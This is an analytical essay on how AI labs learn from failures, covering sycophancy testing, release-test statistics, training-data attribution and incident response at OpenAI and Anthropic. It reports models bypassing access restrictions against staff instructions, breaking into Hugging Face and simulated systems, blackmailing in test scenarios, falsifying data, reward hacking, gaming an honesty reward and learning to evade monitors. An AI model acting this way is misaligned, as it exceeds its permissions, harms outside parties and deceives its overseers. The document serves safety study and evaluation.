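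An investigation can reasonably stop when asking "why" again would no longer change what anyone does. At the shop, that may be once someone is responsible for removing old policies. Anthropic's inquiry had to go further, because the model's faults followed from a choice between two versions, and that choice was based on tests that made the difference between them look like noise.

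## Turning the failure into a test that can block a release

Anthropic had tests that compared its two versions of Mythos 5, although the difference looked like noise in the results. In April 2025, OpenAI shipped a sycophantic version of GPT-4o without any release test for sycophancy. GPT-4o was then the default model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week.

### How the sycophantic update passed

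The update combined several changes, including the reward for users' thumbs-up clicks, better use of memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI later suspected that together they had tipped the model into flattery, so testing each one separately wouldn't have been enough.

The combined version then did well on fixed sets of questions, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test liked it. The A/B result was weaker evidence than it looked, because the test counted approving clicks as a sign of quality and OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn them. A flattering model was therefore likely to pass.

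Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while but hadn't told its testers to look for it, and some of them were more concerned about tone and style. The company weighed the testers' vague unease against good numbers and released the update, which it later described as "the wrong call". Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting the numbers over the testers.

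User feedback soon led OpenAI to edit the prompt on Sunday night and roll back the update on Monday. In its first public explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback.

The Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but nothing in the release process checked for it. On 2 May the company promised to add sycophancy tests and to treat problems with personality, reliability, deception and hallucination as possible grounds for blocking a launch. If necessary, it would block a launch based on indirect measurements or testers' judgement, even when A/B tests looked good.

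### Whether the promise held

OpenAI had a sycophancy test within about three months. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the sycophancy score, where lower is better, fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, so the improvement in the test score may partly reflect the model learning to satisfy that kind of scoring.

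It is harder to tell whether such a test can stop a release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gives no sycophancy score, but it does cover emotional reliance, meaning unhealthy attachment to ChatGPT, for which the company had recently created a test. GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse on emotional reliance than its predecessor in prepared conversations and, with low statistical confidence, in early A/B tests. OpenAI released the model and said it was investigating.

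OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) has no sycophancy score either. That model did worse than its predecessor on prepared conversations about self-harm, but OpenAI saw no increase in bad responses during online tests and released it. As in April 2025, a good online result outweighed a warning. This time the online test looked for bad responses instead of counting likes, which is an improvement. However, OpenAI had explained in the GPT-5.1 document that small A/B tests give very uncertain results when the failure is rare. The new model improved on emotional reliance, where OpenAI found that 99.2% of its responses in simulated conversations followed policy, up from 95.2%.

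These releases are consistent with OpenAI's promise, which was to consider such problems as grounds for blocking a release. OpenAI could have considered a worse score and released the model anyway. A version it blocked might never get a system card. The clearest change came in September 2026, when OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) announced new alignment tests that can block a model before the company's own staff use it widely as a coding agent.

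### What outsiders measured

Outside tests support the claim that GPT-5 flattered people less. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of more than 1,000 conversation turns, found that ChatGPT reinforced delusions less with GPT-5 than with GPT-4o, although it was still sycophantic and rarely pushed back. ChatGPT's average score for intensity of sycophancy in the audit fell by about half, from 1.66 to 0.78, according to figures quoted in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026).

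How much sycophancy remains depends on how it is defined. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that GPT-5 still did poorly on *ELEPHANT* (2025), which tests whether a model protects users' self-image when they deserve criticism. They add that ELEPHANT ranked a Gemini model from Google as the least sycophantic, while SycEval, which tests whether a model gives in when a user disputes a fact, ranked Gemini as the most. Of the 106 experts they surveyed, 94% considered sycophancy a significant problem, but the experts disagreed about whether behaviour such as softening criticism counts. A lab that promises to test for sycophancy therefore has to specify which kind it will test for.

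Klem and Peters used ELEPHANT to compare chatbots' consumer apps with their developer interfaces. They gave four chatbots 1,000 posts by people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, along with pairs of posts describing the same quarrel from opposite sides. Across all the measures, ChatGPT-5.3 was sycophantic in 81.6% of cases in the consumer app and 63.6% through the developer interface. These figures are high partly because the test counts sympathy and gentle wording, which can be appropriate. Telling both sides of a quarrel that they are in the right is harder to excuse, and ChatGPT did this 24 percentage points more often in the app.

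Two of the other three chatbots were also more sycophantic overall in their apps than through the developer interface, while DeepSeek's was less sycophantic in its app. The study can't show why, though the apps' system prompts are an obvious possible explanation. A lab that runs its release tests only through the developer interface could miss behaviour that most of its users will see, so it should also test the finished product.

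### A result posted in the wrong place

In July 2026, OpenAI described a different kind of failure in an experimental model that could work alone for long periods. Staff gave it a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible, and told it to post its results only to Slack, a workplace chat service. The contest's instructions said to submit results on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour finding a way past the restrictions on its outside access, then submitted its results on GitHub as the contest instructed.

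OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that staff quickly closed the submission. By then other contestants had seen the method, and six later record-setting entries cite it, so a rollback couldn't have undone its spread.

After this and similar incidents, OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new tests from the failures it had seen. It also found that its models got worse at retaining instructions during long tasks, and trained this one to retain them better. Staff then replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. These caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. The company restored limited access and had seen no serious circumvention several weeks later.

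This was a much fuller response than a prompt edit and a rollback. OpenAI also says that when the model improved on tests written from real incidents, it behaved more safely in real use, which is the best reason to write such tests. But OpenAI gives no figures for that improvement or for the replays, and acknowledges that the model may not repeat its misbehaviour in a replay.

### Forty-seven prompts for one rule and none for another

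A critic with several decades' experience of verifying computer chips and self-driving cars noticed that OpenAI's report never mentions the Model Spec. According to The Foretellix CTO Blog (2026), two of the Model Spec's provisions applied to the contest: an explicit instruction from the person in charge outranks instructions found in the task material, and a model that is unsure should ask before doing something costly or irreversible. The critic argues that in safety-critical engineering, a public account of a failure that omits the requirement the product violated is a warning sign.

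The critic then counted the prompts in OpenAI's public test suite for the Model Spec. The general rule about whose instructions come first, which is easy to apply, had 47 prompts. There were none for the clauses whose application was disputed: those on users implicitly giving authority to other material (as staff arguably did with the contest's instructions), controlling side effects, and confirming before an irreversible action.

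This count covers only the public suite, and OpenAI says it also uses internal tests for models that act on their own. But the company says its existing tests had not captured these failures, so any internal tests of the clause were inadequate too.

The missing test also makes it harder to choose a repair. Training the model to remember instructions will help if it forgot the one about Slack, but not if it remembered the instruction and gave more weight to the contest's rules. A test could distinguish these explanations by putting the same conflict near the start of some tasks and near the end of others. If the model chooses wrongly near the start, it probably hasn't forgotten the instruction.

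### From one chat to a class of failures

The easiest test to write after an incident replays the incident. At the online shop, an engineer could save the day-45 chat, rerun it, and check that the bot no longer promises a refund. The bot could pass that test and still offer the same customer store credit, or promise a refund to someone who asks more angrily.

Foretellix's critic recommends building a coverage map, which lists the ways such situations can differ, and then sampling from the combinations. For the contest, the map would include who gave the conflicting instruction, whether the action was reversible and how far into the task the conflict arose.

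| What varies | Values |
|---|---|
| What the customer wants | A refund, store credit, a replacement, free delivery |
| What the policy says | Forbids it, doesn't mention it, allows it only on a condition the customer hasn't confirmed |
| How the customer asks | Politely, angrily, claiming an earlier promise, telling the bot to write a confirmation |
| When the question comes | First message, tenth, thirtieth |

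The map has 144 combinations, and the bot fails any of them if its reply commits the shop to something the policy doesn't allow, regardless of wording.

Good evidence supports including the customer who tells the bot to write a confirmation. *Pander Score* (Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt, 2026) measured how far a model's stated view of a claim moves towards the user's, using 349 claims and more than 11,000 prompts written to add no new evidence. A score of 20 means the model moves about a fifth as far as the user. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7 when users discussed a claim and 18 when they assigned a task that took the claim for granted. All 18 models scored worse on tasks, so a test made up only of questions would have understated the problem in every one of them.

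The shop also needs test chats in which it does owe the customer a refund, because otherwise a bot that refuses everyone will pass. Sycophancy tests can have the same gap. In an experiment in *FIGS* (2026), cold replies written to score as well as possible on ELEPHANT, a sycophancy test, passed it, but most failed a separate check for appropriate sympathy.

When a test finds a failure, engineers will want to know what triggered it. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) criticises SycEval for changing the timing and strength of the user's objection together, which makes it hard to tell which made the model give in. The shop can avoid this by comparing chats that differ in only one row of the map.

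Before relying on the new test, the engineer should run it on the version of the bot that made the original promise. If that version passes, the test can't detect the fault it was meant to catch.

### How many runs it takes

If a model fails in a fraction p of independent runs, the chance that n runs show no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. A 100-run test will therefore miss a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs about 90% of the time (0.999¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90).

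| True failure rate | Chance that 100 runs show no failure | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | Less than 0.01% | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 37% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 29,956 |

A handy approximation for the last column is to divide 3 by the failure rate.

The GPT-6 Astra card reports a test in which Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave models a simulated research task and checked whether they falsified data. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100 runs, and Astra in 17 of 10,000. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have had an 84% chance of seeing no falsification.

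Running 21 chats for each of the shop's 144 combinations gives 3,024 chats, enough to detect an overall failure rate of one in 1,000. But if the fault occurs in only one combination, only 21 of those chats can reveal it, and they have a 95% chance of doing so only if the bot fails in at least 13% of such chats. The shop should run more chats in the combinations closest to the original incident and in those where a false promise would cost the most.

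The shop must also decide how many failures will block a release, preferably before anyone sees the results. If a single failure in 3,000 chats blocks it, a good bot that fails once in 10,000 chats has a 26% chance of being blocked. If the shop instead runs 4,750 chats and blocks on two failures, it still stops a bot that fails once in 1,000 chats about 95% of the time, but it stops the better bot only about 8% of the time. The extra chats probably cost less than delaying a good release.

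These calculations assume perfect grading. Another model will usually do the grading, because reading 3,000 chats is tedious. If that model wrongly flags 1% of good replies, then 3,000 runs of a bot that fails once in 1,000 will produce about 30 false alarms and three real failures. A person should therefore read every flagged reply before the shop blocks a release.

### How a passing test wears out

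A test becomes less informative as a lab uses it to improve its models. This happens most directly when the lab trains on the test's own prompts, because the model may learn the right response to those prompts and little else. The critic at Foretellix therefore wants a lab to train on some scenarios from the coverage map and confirm the fix on others the model has never seen.

Using a test to choose between model versions can make its results less reliable, even if nobody trains on it. Suppose a lab has 20 versions of a model, all of which fail in 3% of runs, and tests each version 100 times. There is a 62% chance that at least one version shows no failures. If the lab picks that version, it has picked a lucky score, and the model is no better than the others. A second test with new prompts would probably reveal this.

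Some tests become too easy for newer models. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) ran an older test, SycophancyEval, on recent models, found almost no sycophancy in 720 responses, and interpreted this as a sign that the test no longer worked for such models. But on ten prompts from ELEPHANT, another test, one model accepted the user's questionable account of events half the time. OpenAI similarly decided to stop publishing its standard test for disallowed content because recent models scored close to perfectly, and wrote a harder one. An old test can still be worth running as a quick check that an old fault hasn't come back, but passing it is no longer much evidence about a new model.

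Astra's results show that a model can pass a test built from an incident and still fail a similar one. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while working on very hard hacking exercises. OpenAI then built a test from the hardest of those exercises, each with a tempting but forbidden shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol made a substantial attempt at the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning setting, and Astra never did. OpenAI says it hadn't trained Astra on copies of the test, so this result is better evidence than a score on familiar prompts.

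AISI wrote its own simulation, in which a model facing a difficult exercise seems to have internet access by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it attacked them in 2 of 500. Astra often suspected that the setting was simulated, so AISI doesn't know how far these results apply to real systems. But they support a caution that OpenAI added to its card six days after publication, that seeing no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model will respect every restriction elsewhere.

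### Counting reports after the release

Once a fix is live, the obvious measure is whether people report the failure less often. Suppose the shop received 12 reports of false promises in the month before a fix and 5 in the month after, with the same number of chats. False promises would appear to have fallen by more than half.

If the fix had done nothing, each of the 17 reports would have been equally likely to come in either month, like a coin toss. The chance of a drop at least this large, with five or fewer reports in the second month, would then be 9,402 in 131,072, or about 7%. The drop is encouraging, but a manager who closes the case on this evidence is taking a risk, and people may also have simply stopped reporting.

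The true risk may be higher because teams tend to act after an unusually bad month. If the shop normally gets eight reports a month and decided on the fix after a month with 12, the next count would probably have been lower even without the fix. Comparing the new count with the past year's average would be fairer.

Waiting another month would also help. If the same rates continue, the shop can compare 24 reports from the two months before the fix with 10 from the two months after. If the underlying rate had not changed, the chance of a fall at least that large would be about 1%. Alternatively, the shop can run the 3,024 test chats on both the old and the new version, without waiting for more customers to receive false promises.

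## Changing the training

When a test blocks a release, the lab can keep the old version in service or put a filter on the new one, but to fix the new model itself it has to change what the model learns. Staff have to find the data, reward or task that taught the unwanted behaviour, which is often the hardest part, and change it. Then they train again from a point before the model picked the behaviour up, and check that nothing else got worse.

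### Finding what taught the behaviour

OpenAI traced why its models mentioned goblins by using answers from reinforcement learning, where a model answers the same task many times. Staff used Codex to compare answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins with answers to the same task that didn't, and looked at how the rewards had scored them. The reward for the Nerdy personality scored the answers with goblins or gremlins higher in 76.2% of the datasets they checked.

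Removing that reward would not have been enough. Labs often reuse a model's answers as examples for later training, so a habit that began with one reward can reach the next model through the examples. GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples contained many goblins and gremlins, and staff also found raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI therefore filtered the training data as well. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

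Few faults can be traced by searching the training data for a word. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, by Xiao and Aranguri (2026), deals with a harder case in OLMo 2, whose training data is public. After one stage of training, OLMo 2 refused certain harmful requests. After the next, it complied if the request came with a formatting instruction, such as a limit of 50 words. That stage used pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair marked as better. Xiao and Aranguri measured how the model's internal activity differed between complying and refusing, then ranked all 378,000 pairs by how closely they matched that difference. In many of the top-ranked pairs, the answer marked as better complied with a harmful request.

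Removing the 30,000 top-ranked pairs and retraining the model cut harmful replies by 63%. Scores for maths, following instructions and avoiding needless refusals held up. Swapping the labels on the suspect pairs instead cut harmful replies by 78%, with a small loss in maths. Twenty other models had written the answers in the dataset, and leaving out answers from the four worst models cut harmful replies by 84%. The ranking cost about $30 in computing, compared with $500 for having another model judge every pair.

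The approach can also fail badly. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, tried to remove seven habits from a later OLMo model, including telling users that their feelings are valid. Fewer than 0.2% of the training examples contained such wording, yet removing the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible had no more effect than removing 10% at random. Removing all bold formatting from the examples didn't stop the model from using bold. Only the habit of refusing harmful requests clearly responded to filtering.

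Rosser and Lee suspect that earlier training had already given the model a chatbot's character with most of these habits, and that almost any further training brought it out. Training on coding problems alone produced most of the habits. The experiment used 1% of the usual data and adjusted only a small add-on to the model, so full-scale training might give different results. But the method did work on a fault they had planted. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, and a judge model flagged 97% of the bad examples. Removing the flagged examples eliminated the misbehaviour. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), which also used planted faults, found filtering less reliable for broad traits than for narrow ones.

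So a lab has a good chance of filtering out a behaviour that came from a limited set of examples. If the refund promises came from a batch of mislabelled support chats, engineers can remove the batch. But there may be no such batch if the model makes these promises because of a general tendency to please users.

### Training on the failing cases

A lab can also leave the source alone and train the model on good behaviour in the situations where it failed. For the shop's chatbot, that might mean thousands of sample chats in which it politely refuses a late refund.

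In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works. In fictional scenarios, Anthropic's Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down, or sabotaged research. The researchers generated scenarios much like the ones in the test and kept about 10,000 in which the assistant did not misbehave. They trained Claude Sonnet 4 on these, then compared the result with those from other kinds of training data.

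| Training data | Amount | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None added | | 22% |
| Resisting temptation in similar scenarios | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with the assistant explaining its reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advising users who face an ethical dilemma | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

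The last row is surprising because the advice looks nothing like the test. In the advice, the user has the dilemma and the assistant only talks about it. But the quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit Anthropic's published principles for Claude, and without that rewriting the rate was 19%.

Anthropic trained two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, on near-copies of the test scenarios. Sonnet 4.5 then almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations very different from those scenarios, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which hadn't had that training. The two models differ in other ways, so the training may not explain the whole gap. Still, anyone who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the problem was solved. Kutasov and colleagues warn that this kind of training can make misalignment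 harder to detect without reducing it much. They do think the training is sensible for fixing a narrow fault, such as one known trick for getting past a model's refusals.

In this case, the source was a gap in the training, not bad data that could be deleted. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had been chats without tools, so the model had learned little about behaving as an agent. The researchers added tools to the existing safety tasks, and the misbehaviour fell substantially, even though the tools were useless for the requests.

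A small fix can sometimes be enough. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) describes three models that became less safe after fine-tuning on data that included harmful examples. One safety example was then enough to restore their earlier level of safety, and adding more began to make the models less useful. These models had been safe before, so the example probably revived something they had already learned. The result is weaker evidence that a small fix would work for behaviour a model never learned.

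Targeted fixes can also carry over to new tests of the same fault. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude agents had looked for ways to train ten kinds of failure out of other models, one at a time. The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, and their best methods also worked on tests they had never seen. But the researchers didn't check whether the improvements last through long reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a new model usually goes through.

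### Three days of training in February

Anthropic's account of 31 August 2026 describes source repair on a model the company was still training. In February, during Claude Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning, staff noticed the model leaving notes for "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies. Some tasks mentioned a reviewer, but the model had begun leaving notes on tasks that didn't. It had also learned to game a reward meant to encourage honesty, by piling on disclaimers and caveats.

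Anthropic went back to a copy of the model saved three days earlier, before it had learned these habits, and changed the environments where it had learned them. Both steps were necessary because the model would have kept the habits without the rollback and would probably have relearned them without the changes. Discarding three days of training is also a small loss compared with finding the fault at the end. A year earlier, Anthropic didn't detect Claude Sonnet 3.7's tendency to reward hack until late in training.

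### Environments faster than anyone could check them

After Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic built tools to catch such problems sooner. It started with a few classifiers, programs that sort behaviour into types, and expanded to an automated review of every environment before and during training. But a person still had to judge each environment the software flagged. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than its systems could vet them, and finding flaws faster than staff could filter or fix them.

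Staff also found that some training had scored the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. Anthropic tries hard to avoid this because it could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. Several configuration errors had caused the scoring, and while tracing them, staff found other problems in code that had become messy over time.

Redwood Research, an AI safety group, points out in *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* that the leak affected about 8% of Mythos Preview's training episodes and had also affected two earlier models. One of those, Claude Opus 4.6, had already had a smaller leak with a different cause. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its process after finding the smaller leak. It guesses that someone could have spotted the larger one in a few hours, and that a fairly reliable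 check would have taken one person a couple of weeks.

The arithmetic supports Redwood on the larger leak. If 8% of episodes are faulty, a random sample of 100 will contain about eight, with about a one in 4,000 chance of containing none. The smaller leak affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so a random sample would have needed about 30,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of including a faulty one.

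In April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month. Staff rebuilt the software around a specification that every reward and environment now has to meet, with safeguards against scoring the chain of thought. The people who had built the environments used the time to test and fix them. During the freeze, Anthropic flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration. A flagged environment could return to training only after someone had fixed it and it had passed a rebuilt review.

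A freeze can clear the review backlog, but it has a lasting effect only if fewer flawed environments arrive afterwards. Suppose 60 flagged environments arrive each week and reviewers can examine 40 properly. The backlog grows by 20 a week and reaches 200 after ten weeks. Five weeks without new arrivals clear it, but if 60 a week then start arriving again, it is back at 200 ten weeks later. A common specification and testing by the owners should reduce the number of flawed environments that arrive.

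Reviewers who aren't given a freeze can also keep up by spending less time on each flag. Anthropic found that some of its reviewers had dismissed genuine flags as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company doesn't explain why, but a heavy workload is a plausible reason, because dismissing a flag closes the case at once, while confirming it means going back to the owner and losing a task that the training run is using. Like the nurse who fetches linen from another ward, a reviewer who clears the queue this way gets the day's work done without the problem reaching the person who could fix its cause.

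Hospital software has the same problem with its alerts. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, studied 112 primary-care clinicians who received more than a million automatic reminders about patients' care. For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one. They were also less likely to accept reminders when more were repeats about the same patient. The number of visits a clinician handled made no difference. The study was observational, and a clinician who ignores a reminder may be right to. But the results suggest a lab should worry about how many poor flags each reviewer sees, as well as how busy the reviewer is.

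One medical centre dealt with this by changing its system to issue fewer alerts. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* reports that staff had been getting an average of 48 alerts per patient admission, of which 92% later proved clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and brought it back with stricter criteria. Alerts fell by 75%, and staff accepted more of them. If the new version kept every clinically significant alert, the share that were significant rose from about one in twelve to one in three.

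Anthropic is tightening its criteria for dismissing a flag, and it expects to make the flags more accurate by working with the environments' owners. Tighter criteria alone would slow reviewers down and lengthen the queue.

Anthropic stopped part of its training again after the July incidents. It paused the higher-risk environments for unreleased models for several weeks so it could install real-time monitoring and strengthen its closed test environments, as it told Axios in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. Most of the training had resumed by the end of August, but some environments remained paused until they could get a manual review or a better monitor.

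### Eighty flawed environments

Anthropic also studied what flawed environments do to a model if nobody removes them. Researchers trained a large Claude model on 80 of the company's real environments. In some, a model had cheated during at least one actual training run. In the others, a quality review had found that cheating was possible.

They then put the model through simulations, some of which drew on the summer's incidents at OpenAI and AISI. Another language model simulated the computer systems, so nothing real was at risk. The model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked simulated systems, including some belonging to outside organisations. It also tampered with its own reward, gave bioweapon-making advice to satisfy a grader, and repeatedly tried to get round safety monitoring so it could cheat. Anthropic ran the cybersecurity simulations on the model from before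 this training and on several of its public models, and none of them misbehaved to the same degree.

In its September follow-up, Anthropic tested models on a simplified version of the attack on Hugging Face. Each model had a hacking exercise that it couldn't complete honestly, and it could get the answer only by breaking into a simulated Hugging Face. The researchers made the break-in easy so that the test would measure willingness rather than skill. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to reward hack made the attack in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did.

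This is good evidence that learning to cheat on training tasks can lead a model to do much worse things elsewhere. Learning only 80 separate tricks would not explain an attack on an outside company. The result also helps justify the effort Anthropic put into its April overhaul.

The experiment is much weaker evidence about what caused Anthropic's own incidents. The researchers picked the 80 environments for their flaws, whereas the company's normal training uses mostly sound environments and some flawed ones. It doesn't show how much cheating it takes to change a model, or whether the amount left in normal training is enough. Comparing the model before and after the extra training shows that the training changed it, but not how much of the change came from the flaws. Measuring that would require a copy trained for as long on sound environments.

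The follow-up contains another reason for doubt. Mythos 5, which was responsible for the most serious July incident, never attacked the simulated Hugging Face. But in a simulation closer to its own incident, it took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for its successor, Mythos 5.1. So the problem with Mythos 5 didn't make it behave like the model that researchers had taught to cheat. Anthropic hypothesizes that flawed environments were partly responsible, and says they were not the only cause.

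Mythos 5's training records contain a more direct clue. In about one training episode in 4,000, the model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying that the website or application was only simulated. Most cases came from a group of computer-use tasks, some of which had a flaw that ruled out the intended solution. The model guessed passwords, reset other people's accounts and, in one case, decided to pay for a ticket with a colleague's credit card. It was right that the setting was simulated, but it used the same argument in July, when the setting was real. Anthropic has since fixed or removed many of these tasks. But the behaviour became rarer as training went on, so the tasks may have exposed the habit without creating it.

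### When to leave the training alone

Some faults should be fixed in the system prompt rather than in the model. The shop's 30-day refund limit, for example, is that shop's own policy. If a lab trained it into a model, the model would give wrong answers to the customers of every shop with a different limit.

Retraining is too expensive for many other faults, such as the goblins in GPT-5.5. Whether to retrain depends on how much harm the fault can do before the next model is ready and how reliably the workaround holds. Early detection also matters, because a fault that staff spot within days takes only days of training to undo, as it did in February.

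Retraining can also create new faults. Mythos Preview learned to bury its answers in caveats from the honesty reward, which was meant to improve the model. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), adding too many safety examples made models refuse harmless requests. Tests can find such faults only in the behavior they measure. Anthropic concedes that its automated researchers could have harmed abilities outside the limited set it tested.

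The most serious risk is that the model learns to hide the behaviour. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 coding tasks and cheats on 200 of them. In 100 cases it deletes the test that its code has to pass, which a monitor always catches. In the other 100 it writes code that detects the test and returns the expected answer, which the monitor always misses. The lab then penalises every case that the monitor catches. The model stops deleting tests, so the monitor no longer detects any cheating. But the other kind of cheating still earns full marks, so it will probably continue and may become more common, and the lab won't know about any of it.

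Redwood Research makes the same point about selecting against the cheating that a developer happens to see. Scoring the chain of thought is risky for a similar reason. If a model loses marks for writing that it plans to cheat, it can raise its score by leaving out the plan and cheating anyway. Redwood guesses that the accidental leaks were not the main reason Claude models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do, but it thinks the leaks make the written reasoning less trustworthy as evidence.

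Repairing the task avoids much of this problem. If engineers rewrite the coding task so that neither trick earns marks, the model gains nothing by cheating, whether or not anyone is watching. When a lab has to penalise what a monitor catches, it can keep a second monitor out of the training and use it only to measure cheating. If the first monitor detects far less cheating after retraining and the second detects as much as before, the model has probably learned to evade the first. When Anthropic installed real-time monitoring in its training environments last summer, it modified the monitor so that training wouldn't reward the model for evading it.

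## Changing the rules under which models are trained and released

By July 2026, OpenAI had monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it didn't run them on the cybersecurity tests in which its models broke into Hugging Face, and its rules didn't yet require it to. Preventing a repeat therefore meant changing the company's deployment rules as well as its software.

Argyris thought that organisations seldom revise rules at this level, even when people inside them know that something is wrong.

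### Why people leave the rules alone

Argyris developed his explanation with Donald Schön, a philosopher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in *Theory in Practice* (1974) and *Organizational Learning* (1978). They compared the principles people said they followed with the ones their behaviour implied. Most people said they valued openness, but when a conversation might become embarrassing, they tried to stay in control, win the argument, avoid upsetting anyone and appear rational.

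These aims give people reasons to leave a mistake alone. Suppose an engineer at a lab thinks a test is badly isolated. Saying so would embarrass the manager who approved it, so the engineer hints at the problem or keeps quiet. Admitting to holding back would be just as awkward, so nobody can discuss the problem or why they are avoiding it. Argyris called such habits defensive routines. They protect people from embarrassment but also keep them from finding out what caused it.

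Managers often set off these routines with mixed messages. A manager might tell the engineer to stop a test whenever something looks wrong, and also never to miss a deadline. The engineer can't always do both, and asking which matters more would imply that the manager's instructions made no sense. The nurse managers whose supervisors wanted them both to discipline staff for errors and to encourage error reports faced a similar conflict.

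Single-loop corrections cause less trouble because they rarely threaten anyone. An engineer can patch a faulty program without criticising a colleague's judgement, but asking why the lab runs such tests without monitors means questioning a decision that someone senior probably made.

### Argyris's evidence

Much of the evidence came from difficult conversations that Argyris asked people to recall and write down in two columns, with what each person said on the right and their own unspoken thoughts on the left. The left column typically contained the criticism that would have been most useful to the other person.

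In another exercise, people read what a manager had said to an employee whose work had got worse. Most readers thought the manager had been too blunt and had put the employee on the defensive. They then advised the manager just as bluntly, without noticing. Argyris reported the same pattern in thousands of people of different ages, nationalities and levels of education.

He also spent years studying management consultants, whose job was to help other organisations learn. When a manager asked one team to review its own disappointing work, the consultants blamed unclear goals, unfair leaders and stupid clients.

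*Double Loop Learning in Organizations* (1977) describes the case closest to an AI incident. A large company lost more than $100 million on a product before top management dropped it. At least five people, including three plant managers, had known six years earlier that the product was a failure. At first they hoped hard work would solve the problems. Later they wrote frank memos, but the managers above them softened the bad news before passing it up.

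The theory is hard to test because almost any response can count in its favour. A manager who admits to hiding bad news confirms the theory, and one who denies it may be showing the defensiveness the theory predicts. Argyris's methods make this worse. His subjects wrote down their unspoken thoughts from memory, often in a seminar on this subject, and he interpreted the results while also teaching the remedy. He usually had no comparison group.

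The theory also claims too much. If nearly everyone behaves defensively, defensiveness can't explain why some organisations change their rules and others don't. Edmondson's hospital units differed a good deal in how openly people discussed mistakes. The narrower claim, that fear of embarrassment keeps bad news from people who could act on it, is easier to check. An investigator can compare what staff knew with what their managers heard, and find out why the two differ.

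### Three chances before the break-in

On 16 July 2026, Hugging Face announced that someone had broken into its systems. OpenAI, a customer, contacted Hugging Face the next day to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found evidence that the intruders were probably its own models.

The models had been working on hacking exercises in an internal test and had gone looking for the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol took part, but most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August shows that staff had noticed related behaviour three times before the break-in began on 11 July.

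| Date | Who noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team, which saw unauthorised communication and forbidden internet access | The report describes no action |
| 27 June | On-call responders, after an automatic alert | Traced the activity to a hacking test and advised that the test didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | Incident responders, after an internal service failed | Took the service offline, revoked credentials and closed the known holes; tests resumed on 7 July |
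| 19 July | Responders, after another alert | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

On 8 May, 64 days before the break-in, an agent with an impossible task tried and failed to get internet access. In OpenAI's account, staff first noticed such behaviour in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. So the company had weeks, but probably not two months, to raise the alarm.

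OpenAI does not explain why the May sighting was not taken further, or why the on-call staff let the test continue in June. In June, the staff may have considered the investigation finished once they traced the suspicious activity to a hacking test, since such a test is supposed to produce hacking.

The July response was more thorough. Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. They blocked the routes they knew about, and OpenAI told the outside company that made the software about the flaw. By Tucker and Edmondson's standard, this was second-order problem solving, because it alerted someone who could remove the cause. But it addressed only the software flaw, so it was still a workaround for the behaviour of models that looked for such flaws when they got stuck. The models had internet access again on 8 July, the day after the tests resumed.

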